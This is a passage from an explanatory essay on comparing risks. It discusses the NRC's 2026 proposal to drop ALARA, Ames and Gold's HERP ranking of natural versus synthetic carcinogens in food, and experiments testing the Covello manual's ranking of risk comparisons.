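People also try to reduce their exposure to natural radiation when they can. The EPA advises Americans to fix their homes if radon exceeds about 150 becquerels per cubic metre, and European Union law requires member states to set reference levels no higher than 300. A pipe and a fan under the floor will usually lower the level. But nobody proposes to shield Denver from cosmic rays, which would be far too expensive. Both decisions depend on how much harm people can avoid and at what cost.

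ALARA applies the same reasoning to artificial sources. Dose limits set a maximum, and ALARA requires operators to stay as far below it as is practical (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). To decide what is reasonable, an operator can compare the cost of a measure with the value of the dose it avoids. In its guidance, the NRC values each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten) at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. At the agency's risk factor, that is about $10 million per cancer death avoided.

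Suppose a shield would spare each of ten workers 0.1 rem a year for 20 years. It would avoid 20 person-rem, worth $104,000. The operator should install it if it costs $60,000 but not if it costs $500,000, whatever the workers' background dose is.

Defenders of the background comparison have two good replies, neither of which assumes that a dose below background is acceptable. The first is that companies often spend more on reducing doses than this calculation justifies. The NRC reports that the amounts operators will spend to avoid a person-rem vary widely and generally far exceed its own figure. That money would save more lives if spent almost anywhere else, including on radon. The second is that comparison with background is the easiest way for someone with no feel for a microsievert to grasp the size of a dose. Someone who learns that a plant adds the equivalent of one extra day of natural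 radiation a year has learned something true and useful.

### Executive Order 14300 and the end of ALARA

President Trump's order of 23 May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), does use that premise, or something close to it. Trump blamed the slow growth of nuclear power partly on safety models in which no dose is safe. According to the order, these models "lack sound scientific basis" and have absurd consequences, such as requiring plants to protect people from radiation "below naturally occurring levels". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), criticizes a culture that makes plants emit as little as possible, "including below naturally-occurring levels".

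Both phrases could mislead. American rules limit the dose a plant adds, and none requires a plant to bring anyone's total dose below the natural level. Limiting an addition smaller than background would be irrational if such additions did no harm, but under the linear model they do. The accusation therefore depends on the order's other claim, that the model is wrong.

The order's next sentence makes a stronger point, that other ways of producing energy also carry risks, such as air pollution. This compares real options, as Cohen did with nuclear power and coal. It could justify relaxing a rule even if every millisievert did some harm, provided the relaxed rule led to more reactors and less coal.

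Trump told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, consider fixed limits instead, and finish within 18 months. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, removed ALARA from its rules sooner. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, writes that it did so in 2025 without a public rulemaking, while the law firm Pillsbury dates the change to January 2026 and notes that nothing directly replaced ALARA. Also in January 2026, CRCPD (2026), the association of state radiation-control officials, warned the NRC that dropping ALARA could raise the routine doses of workers and the public.

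The NRC announced its own proposal on 1 July 2026. It kept the linear model because no alternative had enough scientific support to base regulation on, and it rejected fixed limits below which doses would be treated as harmless. But it proposed removing ALARA from all its regulations, arguing that a duty to keep doses "reasonably" low had become a duty to keep reducing them indefinitely. Operators would instead follow a "graded approach", in which specified precautions begin at specified doses.

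| | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit for workers | 50 mSv | 50 mSv, but up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year average stays below 50 |
| Yearly limit for the public | 1 mSv | 1 mSv, with higher limits case by case |
| Doses below the limits | As low as reasonably achievable | Set precautions; for the public, no analysis needed below 0.25 mSv |
| Constraint on releases into the environment | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.25 mSv a year, or more (up to 1 mSv) if reductions cost too much |

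In the NRC (2026) press release, the chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged." The main numerical limits are the same, but the exceptions to them are substantial. A worker who received 100 mSv in a year would have a nominal one-in-200 risk of dying from that dose.

To justify the higher constraint on releases, the NRC used the argument from a small percentage. Someone who received 0.25 mSv a year for 70 years would have an additional risk of fatal cancer of about 0.09%, up from 0.035% under the present constraint. The agency compared this with the 1% risk from background radiation and the 20% chance that an American dies of cancer from any cause. But the 20% is irrelevant, as in Hansson's example of the two chemicals. The additional risk is nearly nine in 10,000, whereas the EPA generally aims for a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in 10,000 at contaminated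 sites.

The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), a nuclear watchdog, made this complaint in its comment on the proposal. It quoted Ramona Trovato, a former head of the EPA's radiation office, who said that radiation should not be "a privileged pollutant". Trovato's principle is hard to fault in theory but would be difficult to apply. A lifetime risk of one in 10,000 corresponds to about 0.03 mSv a year, or 1% of background. Nobody could measure such an addition in people's total doses, so regulators have to calculate it from a plant's releases, as they already do.

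The change may have less effect than either side expects. In an EPA study of 412 facilities, the most exposed neighbour received no more than 0.01 mSv a year from air emissions at most sites, and no more than 0.1 mSv at any. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the Associated Press that companies would not "let everything run up to the limits" (Fortune, 2026). But if existing plants carry on as before, they will also save little. The NRC expects the industry and regulators together to save about $10.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year, or 20 millirem each for 100,000 people, would cancel that out. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who broadly supports the proposal, told Nuclear News that the savings were "quite small" and that workers might demand higher pay if they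 thought their risk had risen. A larger benefit would have to come from new reactors that the old rule would have delayed or prevented, and the NRC did not estimate that benefit.

The NRC maintains that reducing public doses below the 1 mSv limit is not in itself necessary for safety, but it also accepts a model in which 1 mSv a year for life kills one person in about 290. It can consistently hold both views only by judging that a risk of that size is acceptable. Its position therefore rests on a value judgment rather than a finding that doses below the limit are harmless. ALARA had made that judgment less important, because it required operators to reduce the risk wherever they reasonably could.

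Critics on both sides remain unsatisfied. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, calls the changes "deeply flawed" in its *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) and wants the NRC to redo or abandon them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants a formal review of whether the evidence better fits a threshold, or even hormesis, the hypothesis that small doses are good for people. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear model, finding no compelling evidence for hormesis.

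More than 550 people joined the NRC's public meeting on the proposal in August, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), and comments closed at the end of that month. The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for a final rule, but the NRC had not issued one by early December, so ALARA still applied to the plants and hospitals the NRC regulates. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

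## Natural and synthetic carcinogens in food

Food also has a natural background of chemicals that plants make to poison or repel insects, fungi and grazing animals. From 1987 onwards, Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lois Gold of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory compared these natural pesticides with the traces of synthetic chemicals in food. They concluded that the synthetic traces were probably too small to matter. Their criticism of cancer tests on rats and mice is a good reason to think so. Their comparison of amounts is easier to quote, but it is a much weaker reason to accept the synthetic traces.

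### Where 99.99% comes from

Ames, Profet and Gold (1990), in *Dietary pesticides (99.99% all natural)*, estimated that the average American eats about 1.5 grams of natural pesticides a day. They added up the toxins that chemists had found in the main plant foods in the diet. Coffee supplies about half, because the 13 grams of roasted coffee that the average person uses each day contain about 765 milligrams of caffeine and related plant chemicals. Most of the rest comes from fruit, vegetables and whole grains.

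The figure for synthetic chemicals comes from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) survey that tested food for 200 chemicals, including pesticides and some industrial pollutants. It found 105 of them, and the average person ate 0.09 milligrams a day of the 105 combined. The natural share by weight is therefore 1,500 ÷ 1,500.09, or 99.99%.

The natural total is a rough estimate, but it could be several times too high without changing the percentage much. A bigger problem is that the percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the chemicals are. Based on the concentrations in the paper, about 310 of the 765 milligrams in coffee must be caffeine, which did not cause cancer in rodents. Chemicals that tested negative also make up about half of the synthetic total.

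Toxicologists had tested very few of the natural chemicals. People eat perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 natural plant pesticides and their breakdown products, but only 52, at most about 1%, were among the 1,052 chemicals in Gold's database of long-term animal experiments. Of those 52, 27 (52%) caused cancer in rats or mice. The 27 occur in apples, carrots, lettuce, coffee and dozens of other ordinary foods.

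### The HERP index

Some carcinogens are far more potent than others. Ames, Magaw and Gold, in *Ranking Possible Carcinogenic Hazards* (1987), reported that the potency of chemicals that cause cancer in rodents varies more than ten-millionfold. To allow for this, they calculated an index called HERP, for "human exposure dose/rodent potency dose", in three steps:

1. Take the chemical's TD50 from animal experiments. This is the daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that would halve the proportion of tumour-free animals by the end of a standard lifetime. If no animals would otherwise have had tumours, it gives tumours to half of them.
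2. Estimate how much of the chemical a person takes in each day, and divide by a body weight of 70 kilograms.
3. Express the person's dose as a percentage of the TD50.

HERP = 100 × (daily dose ÷ 70) ÷ TD50

A gram of dried basil contains 3.8 milligrams of estragole, a natural flavour chemical. A 70-kilogram person who eats a gram every day gets a daily dose of 0.054 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Estragole's TD50, the daily dose estimated to halve the share of rodents that stay free of tumours, is 52 milligrams per kilogram. The HERP (human exposure/rodent potency) index expresses the human dose as a percentage of the TD50, which here is about 0.1%.

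Ethylene dibromide (EDB) is a synthetic fumigant once used to kill insects in stored grain. The average American ate 0.42 micrograms of it a day, or 0.000006 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Its TD50 is 1.5, so the HERP is 0.0004%. The basil contains about 9,000 times as much estragole by weight, but EDB is 35 times as potent, so the basil's HERP is about 260 times as high.

The paper suggests chlorinated tap water as a reference point, with a HERP of about 0.001% per litre. A daily beer has a HERP of 2.8% because of its alcohol. Officials had closed 35 polluted wells in California's Santa Clara Valley, but only two of them had a higher HERP than tap water.

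The best support for using the index to set priorities comes from comparing two exposures to the same synthetic chemical, EDB. The EPA had banned EDB for fumigating grain, although its HERP in food was only 0.0004%. Meanwhile, the most heavily exposed workers were inhaling enough to give a HERP of 140%, and the federal workplace safety agency still allowed doses above the TD50. Regulators trying to prevent cancers from EDB should have limited workers' exposure first.

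### What rodent tests can show

Toxicologists usually test chemicals on animals at the maximum tolerated dose, a nearly toxic amount given for most of the animals' lives. They need large doses because a test on a hundred animals would probably miss a cancer that occurs in one in a thousand. Ames and colleagues argue that such doses can cause cancer in a way that small ones can't. A nearly toxic dose keeps killing cells, and the surviving cells divide to replace them. Each division is another chance for a mutation, and inflammation around the dead cells can also damage DNA. If this is how a chemical causes tumours, a dose too small to kill cells may cause none.

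This would help explain why about half of all the chemicals tested cause cancer, whether natural or synthetic. Some evidence also comes from people. A 60-milligram phenobarbital sleeping pill has a HERP of 16%, and many people with epilepsy take more than that every day. Studies of patients who had taken it for decades found no convincing evidence that it caused cancer. In 2001 the EPA concluded that chloroform, the carcinogen in tap water, was unlikely to cause cancer at doses too low to kill cells.

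But high-dose animal tests don't always overstate the risk to people. *Perspectives on Comparing Risks of Environmental Carcinogens* (Perera and Boffetta, 1988) lists several chemicals for which straight-line extrapolation from animals was consistent with the cancers observed in people. One is ethylene oxide, the gas from the Evanston plant. Overstatement is most plausible for chemicals that cause tumours mainly by killing cells, and less so for those that damage DNA directly.

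None of this depends on natural exposures being larger than synthetic ones. Even if plants contained no toxins, the maximum tolerated dose of a synthetic pesticide would still kill a rat's cells, and a trace of it on an apple might still not harm anyone.

Many plant foods contain chemicals that cause cancer in rodents, yet people who eat a lot of fruit and vegetables tend to get less cancer. This suggests that a positive rodent test at a high dose is a poor guide to the effect of a normal serving. It isn't proof, because plants also contain substances that may protect against cancer and could hide some harm. Ames and colleagues make roughly this argument in the 1990 paper. They claim only that the natural exposures may "cast doubt on the relevance" of far smaller synthetic ones, not that natural pesticides cause much human cancer.

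Saying that residues are acceptable because people eat more natural carcinogens is a different argument. This is the fallacy of naturalness again, and it fails whether or not the rodent tests are right. If the tests greatly overstate the danger of small doses, most residues are harmless however much natural pesticide people eat. If the tests are right and harm rises in proportion to dose, the residues cause the same number of extra cancers however many natural pesticides cause, as with radiation under the linear model.

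### Can HERP rank small risks?

The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the criticism of rodent tests. HERP takes a dose that causes many tumours and uses it to compare doses thousands of times smaller. Goodman (1990) defended this in *The Importance of Being Quantitative When Crying "Fallacy"*, arguing that regulators already use high-dose potency and often have nothing better. David Hoel of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, whose comment appeared beside Goodman's, thought the ranking needed many of the same assumptions as the risk estimates that Ames rejected.

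Hoel supposed that cancer risk rises with some power *k* of the dose. If no animals get tumours without the chemical, and HERP is written as a fraction, then:

risk = 0.5 × HERP^*k*

If *k* is 1, harm is proportional to dose. A daily gram of basil then carries a lifetime risk of about 500 in a million, compared with 2 in a million for EDB in grain. But if *k* is 2 for the estragole in basil and 1 for EDB, the risk from basil falls to 0.5 in a million and EDB becomes the more dangerous. The ranking is reliable only if the chemicals have dose-response curves of similar shape, and nobody knows the shapes at such small doses.

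Hoel points out that EDB gave tumours to about 90% of the animals at every dose tested, so the experiments can't show what dose would have given tumours to half of them.

Daniel Wartenberg and Michael Gallo, whose article had started the exchange, found two real chemicals whose potency ranking seemed to reverse with dose. In the experiments they chose, AF-2, a Japanese food preservative, was more potent than vinyl chloride at high doses and less potent at low ones. Goodman objected that they had not followed the usual practice of using the most sensitive animals and organs. When she did, vinyl chloride was more potent, which agreed with their low-dose ranking. Such reversals may be uncommon, but relying on small differences in HERP would be unwise.

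Gold, Slone and colleagues (1992), in *Rodent carcinogens*, extended the ranking to 80 daily exposures and accepted that standard risk assessment would rank them in a similar order. This supports Hoel's view that the two methods are closely related.

### Which chemicals and whose diet

A ranking also depends on which chemicals researchers choose to test. Ames and colleagues acknowledged in 1987 that researchers' preference for testing suspicious chemicals might explain why so many test positive. They did not know whether less suspicious chemicals would test positive less often. The 52 natural pesticides were not a random sample of the diet either, since they included the drugs reserpine and vinblastine.

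Perera and Boffetta objected to the choice of entries in the HERP table. It included comfrey tablets, sake and dried squid, which few Americans ate, but left out some widespread carcinogenic pesticides. It also used a full daily serving for the natural foods but average intake for pesticide residues. Perera and Boffetta recalculated the index using average American intake throughout.

| Exposure | HERP, Ames and colleagues (%) | HERP, Perera and Boffetta (%) |
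|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in beer | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Estragole in basil | 0.1 | Less than 0.0001 |
| Hydrazines in mushrooms | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Aflatoxin in peanut butter (and peanuts, in the second column) | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Daminozide in apples and apple juice | Not listed | 0.02 |
| Chloroform in tap water | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| EDB in grain | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| PCBs (industrial pollutants) in food | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

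Basil's score drops from about 260 times that of EDB to less than a quarter of it, because the average American eats hardly any basil. The original figure is right for someone who eats a gram a day. Mushrooms and peanuts still score higher than EDB and PCBs, but lower than daminozide, a synthetic growth regulator that farmers sprayed on apples. Perera and Boffetta concluded that man-made pollutants were generally comparable with natural carcinogens in the diet. That is fair for many of the entries, though alcohol scores far higher than any residue in food.

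Their figures also show that PCBs in food had a HERP of 0.01% in 1971, before regulation reduced it to 0.0002%. A low level today may therefore be a reason to keep a regulation, because the regulation may have produced it.

Average intake can hide children's higher exposure. Perera and Boffetta report that young children received 5 to 15 times the adult dose of daminozide from apples, apple juice and peanut butter. A child who eats more apples also gets more of the natural chemicals in apples, but toddlers don't usually drink coffee, which supplies half of the natural pesticides in the adult estimate.

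Perera and Boffetta also point out that HERP treats each chemical separately, while people are exposed to many at once and may take in the same one from food, air and water. Ames and colleagues agree that causes of cancer can reinforce each other, as aflatoxin and the hepatitis B virus may do in the liver. Natural chemicals could interact just as synthetic ones do, so this objection makes the comparison less certain but does not show which group is more dangerous.

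### Adaptation and other harms

In a letter to *Science*, Devra Lee Davis of the National Research Council suggested that people might have evolved resistance to the toxins in food. Humans have eaten cooked meat for at least 700,000 years, but industry began making most synthetic chemicals only recently. Cancer in old age has little effect on natural selection because it comes after people have had their children, but Davis argued that most carcinogens also harm reproduction.

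Ames and Gold replied that there was little support for the idea that people have evolved defences against natural chemicals but not synthetic ones. Many foods, including coffee, potatoes and tomatoes, are recent additions to most people's diets. More importantly, the body's main defences are general. The gut sheds its surface cells, enzymes break down many kinds of poison, and cells repair damaged DNA whatever caused it. A companion paper, *Nature's chemicals and synthetic chemicals* (1990), develops this argument. Such defences make it unlikely that the body handles natural and synthetic chemicals very differently overall, but people could still have special resistance to a particular toxin.

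Ellen Silbergeld of the Environmental Defense Fund objected that the ranking considered only cancer, although chemicals can also damage the nervous system or a developing fetus. Ames and colleagues answered that the same method could rank other harms, and tried it on birth defects. Using doses that harm mice, they calculated that drinking a daily beer was about as hazardous as eating a daily kilogram of soil contaminated with one part per billion of dioxin.

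They had also noted that potatoes contain natural chemicals that act on the nervous system in the same way as some insecticides. A 200-gram potato has about 15 milligrams of them, about a sixth of a toxic amount. These examples show that natural chemicals can cause harms other than cancer, but not that any particular pesticide is safe for the nervous system, which requires separate tests.

### The hot tub and the vegetable garden

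Raymond Neutra's letter to *Science* was about consent. Neutra imagined sitting in a hot tub in Berkeley while a neighbour sprinkled in some trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, to avoid paying for legal disposal. The neighbour explained that its HERP was negligible compared with those of the chlorinated water, Neutra's peanut butter sandwich and the basil in the salad. Neutra was reassured but still went to call a lawyer.

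Ames and colleagues replied that the story left out the benefits of modern technology. Neutra's car pollutes the air for people who walk to work, but they benefit from cars in other ways. The reply is reasonable for pesticides on food, since the people who eat the residues may also get cheaper produce. It is less convincing for polluted wells, because the people who drink the water gain little or nothing from the leak.

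Residues are also easier to avoid than natural toxins. Perera and Boffetta argue that practical measures can reduce or eliminate most chemical pollution, while people need plants for food. The American Council on Science and Health's *99.99% of Pesticides We Eat Are Produced by Plants Themselves* jokes that anyone who insists on avoiding all pesticides should stop eating. But shoppers who worry about residues aren't trying to avoid all pesticides, and they can choose apples with less residue without giving up apples.

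Ames and Gold's better reply is that avoiding residues can harm health. Plant breeders developed an insect-resistant celery that needed less spraying, but it contained about eight times as much of a group of natural carcinogens. Breeders also had to withdraw an insect-resistant potato because it was acutely toxic.

Using fewer synthetic pesticides could also make fruit and vegetables more expensive, so that people eat less of them. Ames and Gold report in *Environmental Pollution, Pesticides, and the Prevention of Cancer* (1997) that the quarter of people who eat the least fruit and vegetables get most types of cancer at twice the rate of the quarter who eat the most. Later research found a much weaker link. In a study of nearly 480,000 Europeans, Boffetta and colleagues (2010) found that cancer risk was about 3% lower for each extra 200 grams of fruit and vegetables eaten per day.

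Even the weaker figure supports Ames and Gold. If a person has a 25% chance of getting cancer, a 3% relative increase adds 7,500 in a million. The linear estimate for EDB in grain was 2 in a million. If fruit and vegetables caused only a hundredth of the observed difference, giving up 200 grams a day to avoid a risk of 2 in a million would still add more risk than it removed. This is a good argument against a ban that would make produce much more expensive, but it doesn't apply where farmers can switch to a safer pesticide at the same price.

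### The National Research Council and present rules

In 1993 the National Research Council convened a committee to examine natural carcinogens in the diet and compare them with synthetic ones. The committee accepted much of the factual case in its 1996 report, *Carcinogens and Anticarcinogens in the Human Diet*. People eat more natural carcinogens than synthetic ones, and an analysis of over 200 carcinogens, 65 of them natural, found no clear difference in potency between the two kinds. The committee thought that most individual chemicals of either kind were present at levels too low to pose an appreciable cancer risk, and that excess calories and fat probably caused more cancer in the United States than any of them.

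But the committee did not endorse the ranking. It said that natural chemicals might prove to be the greater concern, but that there were too few data to determine which kind caused more cancer. Few natural chemicals had been tested, and people's intake of most of them was unknown. The committee also noted that regulation had kept most known synthetic carcinogens out of food. It still considered high-dose rodent tests useful for screening, despite their weaknesses as a guide to human risk.

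Congress changed the law on pesticide residues later that year. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, counting exposure from food, water and household use together. It must normally add a tenfold safety margin for children and consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. These requirements address several of Perera and Boffetta's objections, and they don't allow the EPA to accept a residue on the grounds that plants contain more natural pesticide.

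Food colourings come under an older and stricter rule, the Delaney Clause, which forbids any that cause cancer in people or animals at any dose. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval for Red No. 3, a synthetic dye that causes tumours in male rats at high doses. The agency said the dye does not cause cancer in humans the way it does in rats, and that people typically consume far less than the rats did, but the law did not allow it to consider either point. Manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove the dye from food.

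## Advice on which comparisons to use, and tests of that advice

A company or agency that thinks a risk is small, as the FDA did with Red No. 3, still has to explain that risk to people who may disagree. The best-known advice on which comparisons to use is in the 1988 manual for plant managers by Covello and colleagues. Sandman, a coauthor, later said that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which commissioned the manual, mostly wanted the tables of risks in the appendices, and that the three coauthors wrote the rest to soften the tables.

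### Five ranks

The manual sorts 14 types of comparison into five ranks, starting with those its authors expected neighbours to accept most readily. Except for the remark about driving, the examples below are for the ethylene oxide plant in Evanston.

| Rank | Types of comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times; with a standard; with other estimates of the same risk | The risk is 40% lower than a year ago, when the plant installed scrubbers |
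| 2 | Acting or not acting; other solutions; the same risk in other places | At worst, 0.005 extra cancers with new equipment and 0.007 without it |
| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source and all sources of the same harm | In 129 of 130 such towns, no extra cancers; in the other, 876 instead of 875 |
| 4 | With costs; with benefits; with workers' risks; with other risks from the same source; with other causes of the same disease | A yearly chest X-ray carries twice the cancer risk |
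| 5 | Unrelated risks | Driving to the meeting was more dangerous |

The ranks reflect how much each comparison strains the neighbours' trust. Comparing this year's emissions with last year's is obviously relevant. If a manager brings up driving, neighbours may wonder why, and the most likely answer is that the company has already decided for them that the risk is acceptable. Driving is also voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control, unlike the emissions. The authors thought peanut butter might be an even worse choice, because parents who don't think of it as dangerous would find the comparison patronising as well as irrelevant.

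The manual puts comparisons with natural background in the fourth rank when the disease is the same. Its example is that a plant's emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon does. The shared disease makes this somewhat relevant, but the comparison ignores whether a hazard comes from human action or from nature, which matters to many people. A table from the Chemical Manufacturers Association (1988) lists that distinction among the factors that affect public concern, with a warning that comparisons ignoring such factors are likely to backfire. If the disease also differs, the comparison falls to the fifth and lowest rank. The manual puts the comparison between Evanston's emissions and radiation in Denver there, along with comparisons to lightning and insect bites.

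A highly ranked comparison can still be uninformative. Someone who learns that a risk has fallen by 40% still doesn't know how large it is, whereas a comparison with lightning at least gives a sense of scale. A top-ranked comparison can also involve the question of acceptability, since a statement that emissions are half the legal limit relies on a regulator's judgment of what is acceptable. The comparisons between options in the second rank are the most useful for someone making a decision, provided the manager doesn't leave out a safer option, an omission the manual also warns about.

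Some of the figures in the fifth-rank examples are also wrong, or at least inconsistent with the rest of the manual. In one example, the manager tells residents that death from lightning is at least 140 times as likely as cancer from the plant. But the appendix lists lightning at 0.5 deaths per million people a year, and the plant's worst-case risk is two in a million over 70 years, so the ratio is about 17. Another example equates the plant's risk with that of four hours in Denver, but on Wilson's figure of two months per one-in-a-million risk, it equals about four months. Both examples come much closer if the manager uses the company's own estimate of 0.001 cancers and, for Denver, counts only one year of emissions. The first question in Sandman's (1993) checklist for speakers, *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, is whether they are really sure of the data about both risks.

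### Fourteen statements and four groups

The manual's authors based their ranking on experience, not an experiment. Roth, Morgan and colleagues were the first to test it, in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They asked four diverse groups to judge how acceptable they found 14 example statements from the manual.

Participants read about the manager of an ethylene oxide plant who was going to speak to local residents and wanted advice from a friend living elsewhere. Each participant played the friend and rated the statements on seven scales, including whether a statement was clear, whether it would reassure people or build trust, and whether the manager should include it in the talk.

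Roth and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and the manual's predictions. The statement about unrelated risks, which the manual predicted would rate lowest, received fairly good ratings.

The ranking failed this test, but the test had limits. With only 14 statements, a rank correlation must reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test could have missed a moderate relationship, and having more people rate the same statements wouldn't have fixed this. The fifth rank contains only one type of comparison, so its result depended on the wording of a single statement.

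The statements also contained more than comparisons. In one first-rank example, the manager promises further reductions and gives out work and home phone numbers, and a third-rank example ends with a promise to keep the risk as low as possible. Participants who liked these statements may have liked the promises rather than the comparisons.

The unrelated comparison may have done well because of its wording. It began with the manual's recommended disclaimer, that the manager is only trying to show the size of the risk. Roth and colleagues suggested that people tolerated the comparison because it did not claim that the plant's risk was acceptable. Slovic and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the manual, thought this was critical because many speakers leave out the disclaimer. They also objected that the scenario was too calm. They expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with more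 hostile audiences, and called for a test with an angry or distrustful community.

### Adding a conflict

Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection, ran that test in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). Johnson gave the same 14 statements and seven scales to more than 200 New Jersey residents. One version of the questionnaire repeated the original story. In the other, the plant was in the participant's own town, residents were in conflict over its safety, and the manager was a stranger.

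The calm version reproduced the original result, and ratings in the conflict version did not match the manual's ranking either. Johnson also looked separately at people who said the story made them angry, they lived near industry, or they often worried about the long-term effects of pollution, but their preferences did not match the ranking any better. Over half of all ratings were positive, and people's preferences differed so much that no single ranking could have described them well.

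In a further experiment, *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) tested the suggestion about the disclaimer. Johnson gave 303 New Jersey residents ten comparisons, reworded to leave out extras such as promises to reduce the risk. Some participants read about a calm town and others about a town in conflict. For some participants, each comparison ended with the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you."

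That sentence is the conclusion of the acceptability argument, and the manual's advice implies that it would infuriate people, but it did not lower the ratings. On average, every comparison received positive ratings on every scale, with or without the added sentence and with or without the conflict. People were just as likely to think that the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk whether or not they saw the sentence.

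The manual therefore seems to have been right that people hear the unstated conclusion, but wrong about how much they resent it, at least on a questionnaire. The result also weakens the idea that the unrelated comparison did well in 1990 only because it included no claim that the risk was acceptable. It doesn't rule the idea out, because adding a claim isn't quite the same as removing a disclaimer.

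People can also approve of a statement without accepting the plant. The comparisons raised participants' estimates of the plant's benefits but did not significantly reduce their estimates of its risk. People who read about the conflict and also saw the added sentence found the plant's risk less acceptable than people who read about the calm town. The conflict alone might account for that difference, but the sentence evidently did not persuade them.

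### Questionnaires and public meetings

*Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson 2003), a summary of this research for the state, also describes two focus groups with 22 people in all. Unlike the questionnaires, these discussions produced the reaction the manual predicted. Without being asked, participants said they disliked comparisons between industrial risks and smoking or driving. They were uneasy or even hostile when a business or government used comparisons to explain its own activities, because they felt they had no control over those decisions. They did want comparisons that would help with their own decisions, for example about radon or drinking water.

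A focus group of 22 is weak evidence about the public, but the questionnaires also fail to reproduce the situation the manual warns about, in which a manager speaks to angry neighbours at a public meeting. Someone reading alone about an imaginary plant has no neighbours to agree with and nothing to lose if the manager is wrong. Johnson found only scanty, anecdotal evidence that people respond better to written comparisons than to spoken ones, and recommended further study. Many of the experiments also relied on volunteers, such as members of parent-teacher organisations and Scout groups, who may be more patient than people who come to a meeting to oppose a plant.

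When Sandman put the manual online in 2001, an introductory note conceded that research had not supported all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions" but said that the advice about the worst comparisons "holds firm". That may be true for public meetings, but the claim still rests mainly on practitioners' experience. No experiment described here had a manager try different comparisons in front of a real crowd.

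Johnson and Caron Chess also studied comparisons with official standards, which the manual puts in the first rank. They asked people living near factories about pollution limits, and about half doubted that the government would set them properly. The researchers also gave people different versions of a story about an industrial chemical in a source of drinking water. The chemical's level in the source was slightly above or slightly below the health standard, and after treatment it was either just below the standard or half of it. People were very concerned in every version. The comparison may have failed to reassure them because they didn't trust the standard, or because any amount of the chemical in their water seemed too much.

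Another of Johnson's experiments used a comparison from the second rank, with the same risk in other places. Customers of two water utilities read a mock report on the quality of their tap water. They thought better of their water after seeing figures for other utilities, but were no less concerned about its safety.

### Official guidance

The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) appeared before any of these tests. Its committee advised government agencies and large companies to avoid comparing "unlike" risks in general. Comparing voluntary risks with involuntary ones, or natural with technological ones, was rarely a good idea. The committee thought comparisons could be useful for three purposes:

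- helping people understand a small probability, for instance by comparing it with a familiar risk of the same type
- comparing the options in a decision, such as flying or driving to the same place, or a pesticide and its likely substitute
- showing how much different causes contribute to the same hazard, such as radon and smoking to lung cancer

The last of these is close to a type that Covello and colleagues put in the fourth rank. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a comparison's purpose matters more than its type. Comparing radon with smoking can help a family decide what to do about lung cancer, whereas a company that compares its emissions with radon is usually trying to show that it needn't do anything.

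For the first purpose, the committee suggested 300 miles of driving as an example of a one-in-a-million risk. That figure came from Wilson and was probably several times too high. Even a comparison of an approved type can mislead people if the estimate of the familiar risk is wrong.

The committee stated that comparisons of diverse risks had "proven pitfalls". But it also called for research on when two risks are similar enough to compare without misleading or angering people. Its advice drew on a growing research literature and on its members' experience, and on this point it must have relied heavily on experience. The National Research Council's summary also states that comparison alone cannot establish an acceptable level of risk, a conclusion that does not depend on how audiences react to the comparison.

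Experience continued to influence the advice after the first test. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) described a stage that risk communicators have to outgrow, in which they believe it is enough to show people that they have accepted similar risks. Fischhoff had helped run the 1990 test, in which unrelated comparisons did fairly well. Yet the essay cites evidence, which it calls anecdotal, that communicators found such comparisons unpopular in practice.

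Johnson's suggestions for New Jersey's environmental staff in 2003 rest much more directly on experiments. Staff who call a risk acceptable should make clear that this is the agency's judgment and that others may disagree. They should mention likely criticisms of a comparison and answer them in advance, which had protected a comparison from later attack in a repeat of the mock asbestos trial, described in Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*. They should also not make comparisons the centre of their message, because people cared far more about what someone was doing to reduce a risk than about its size. Promises to keep looking for further reductions went down particularly well. (They should be promises that the agency or company can keep.)

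In *How to Do Risk Comparisons*, a handout on crisis communication, Sandman (2004) suggests comparing a risk with both a larger one and a smaller one. In Evanston, the manager could say that the plant's worst-case risk is about half that of living in a brick house and about nine times that of the asbestos in the mock trial's school. This seems fairer than listing only larger risks, though the handout cites no test of the advice.

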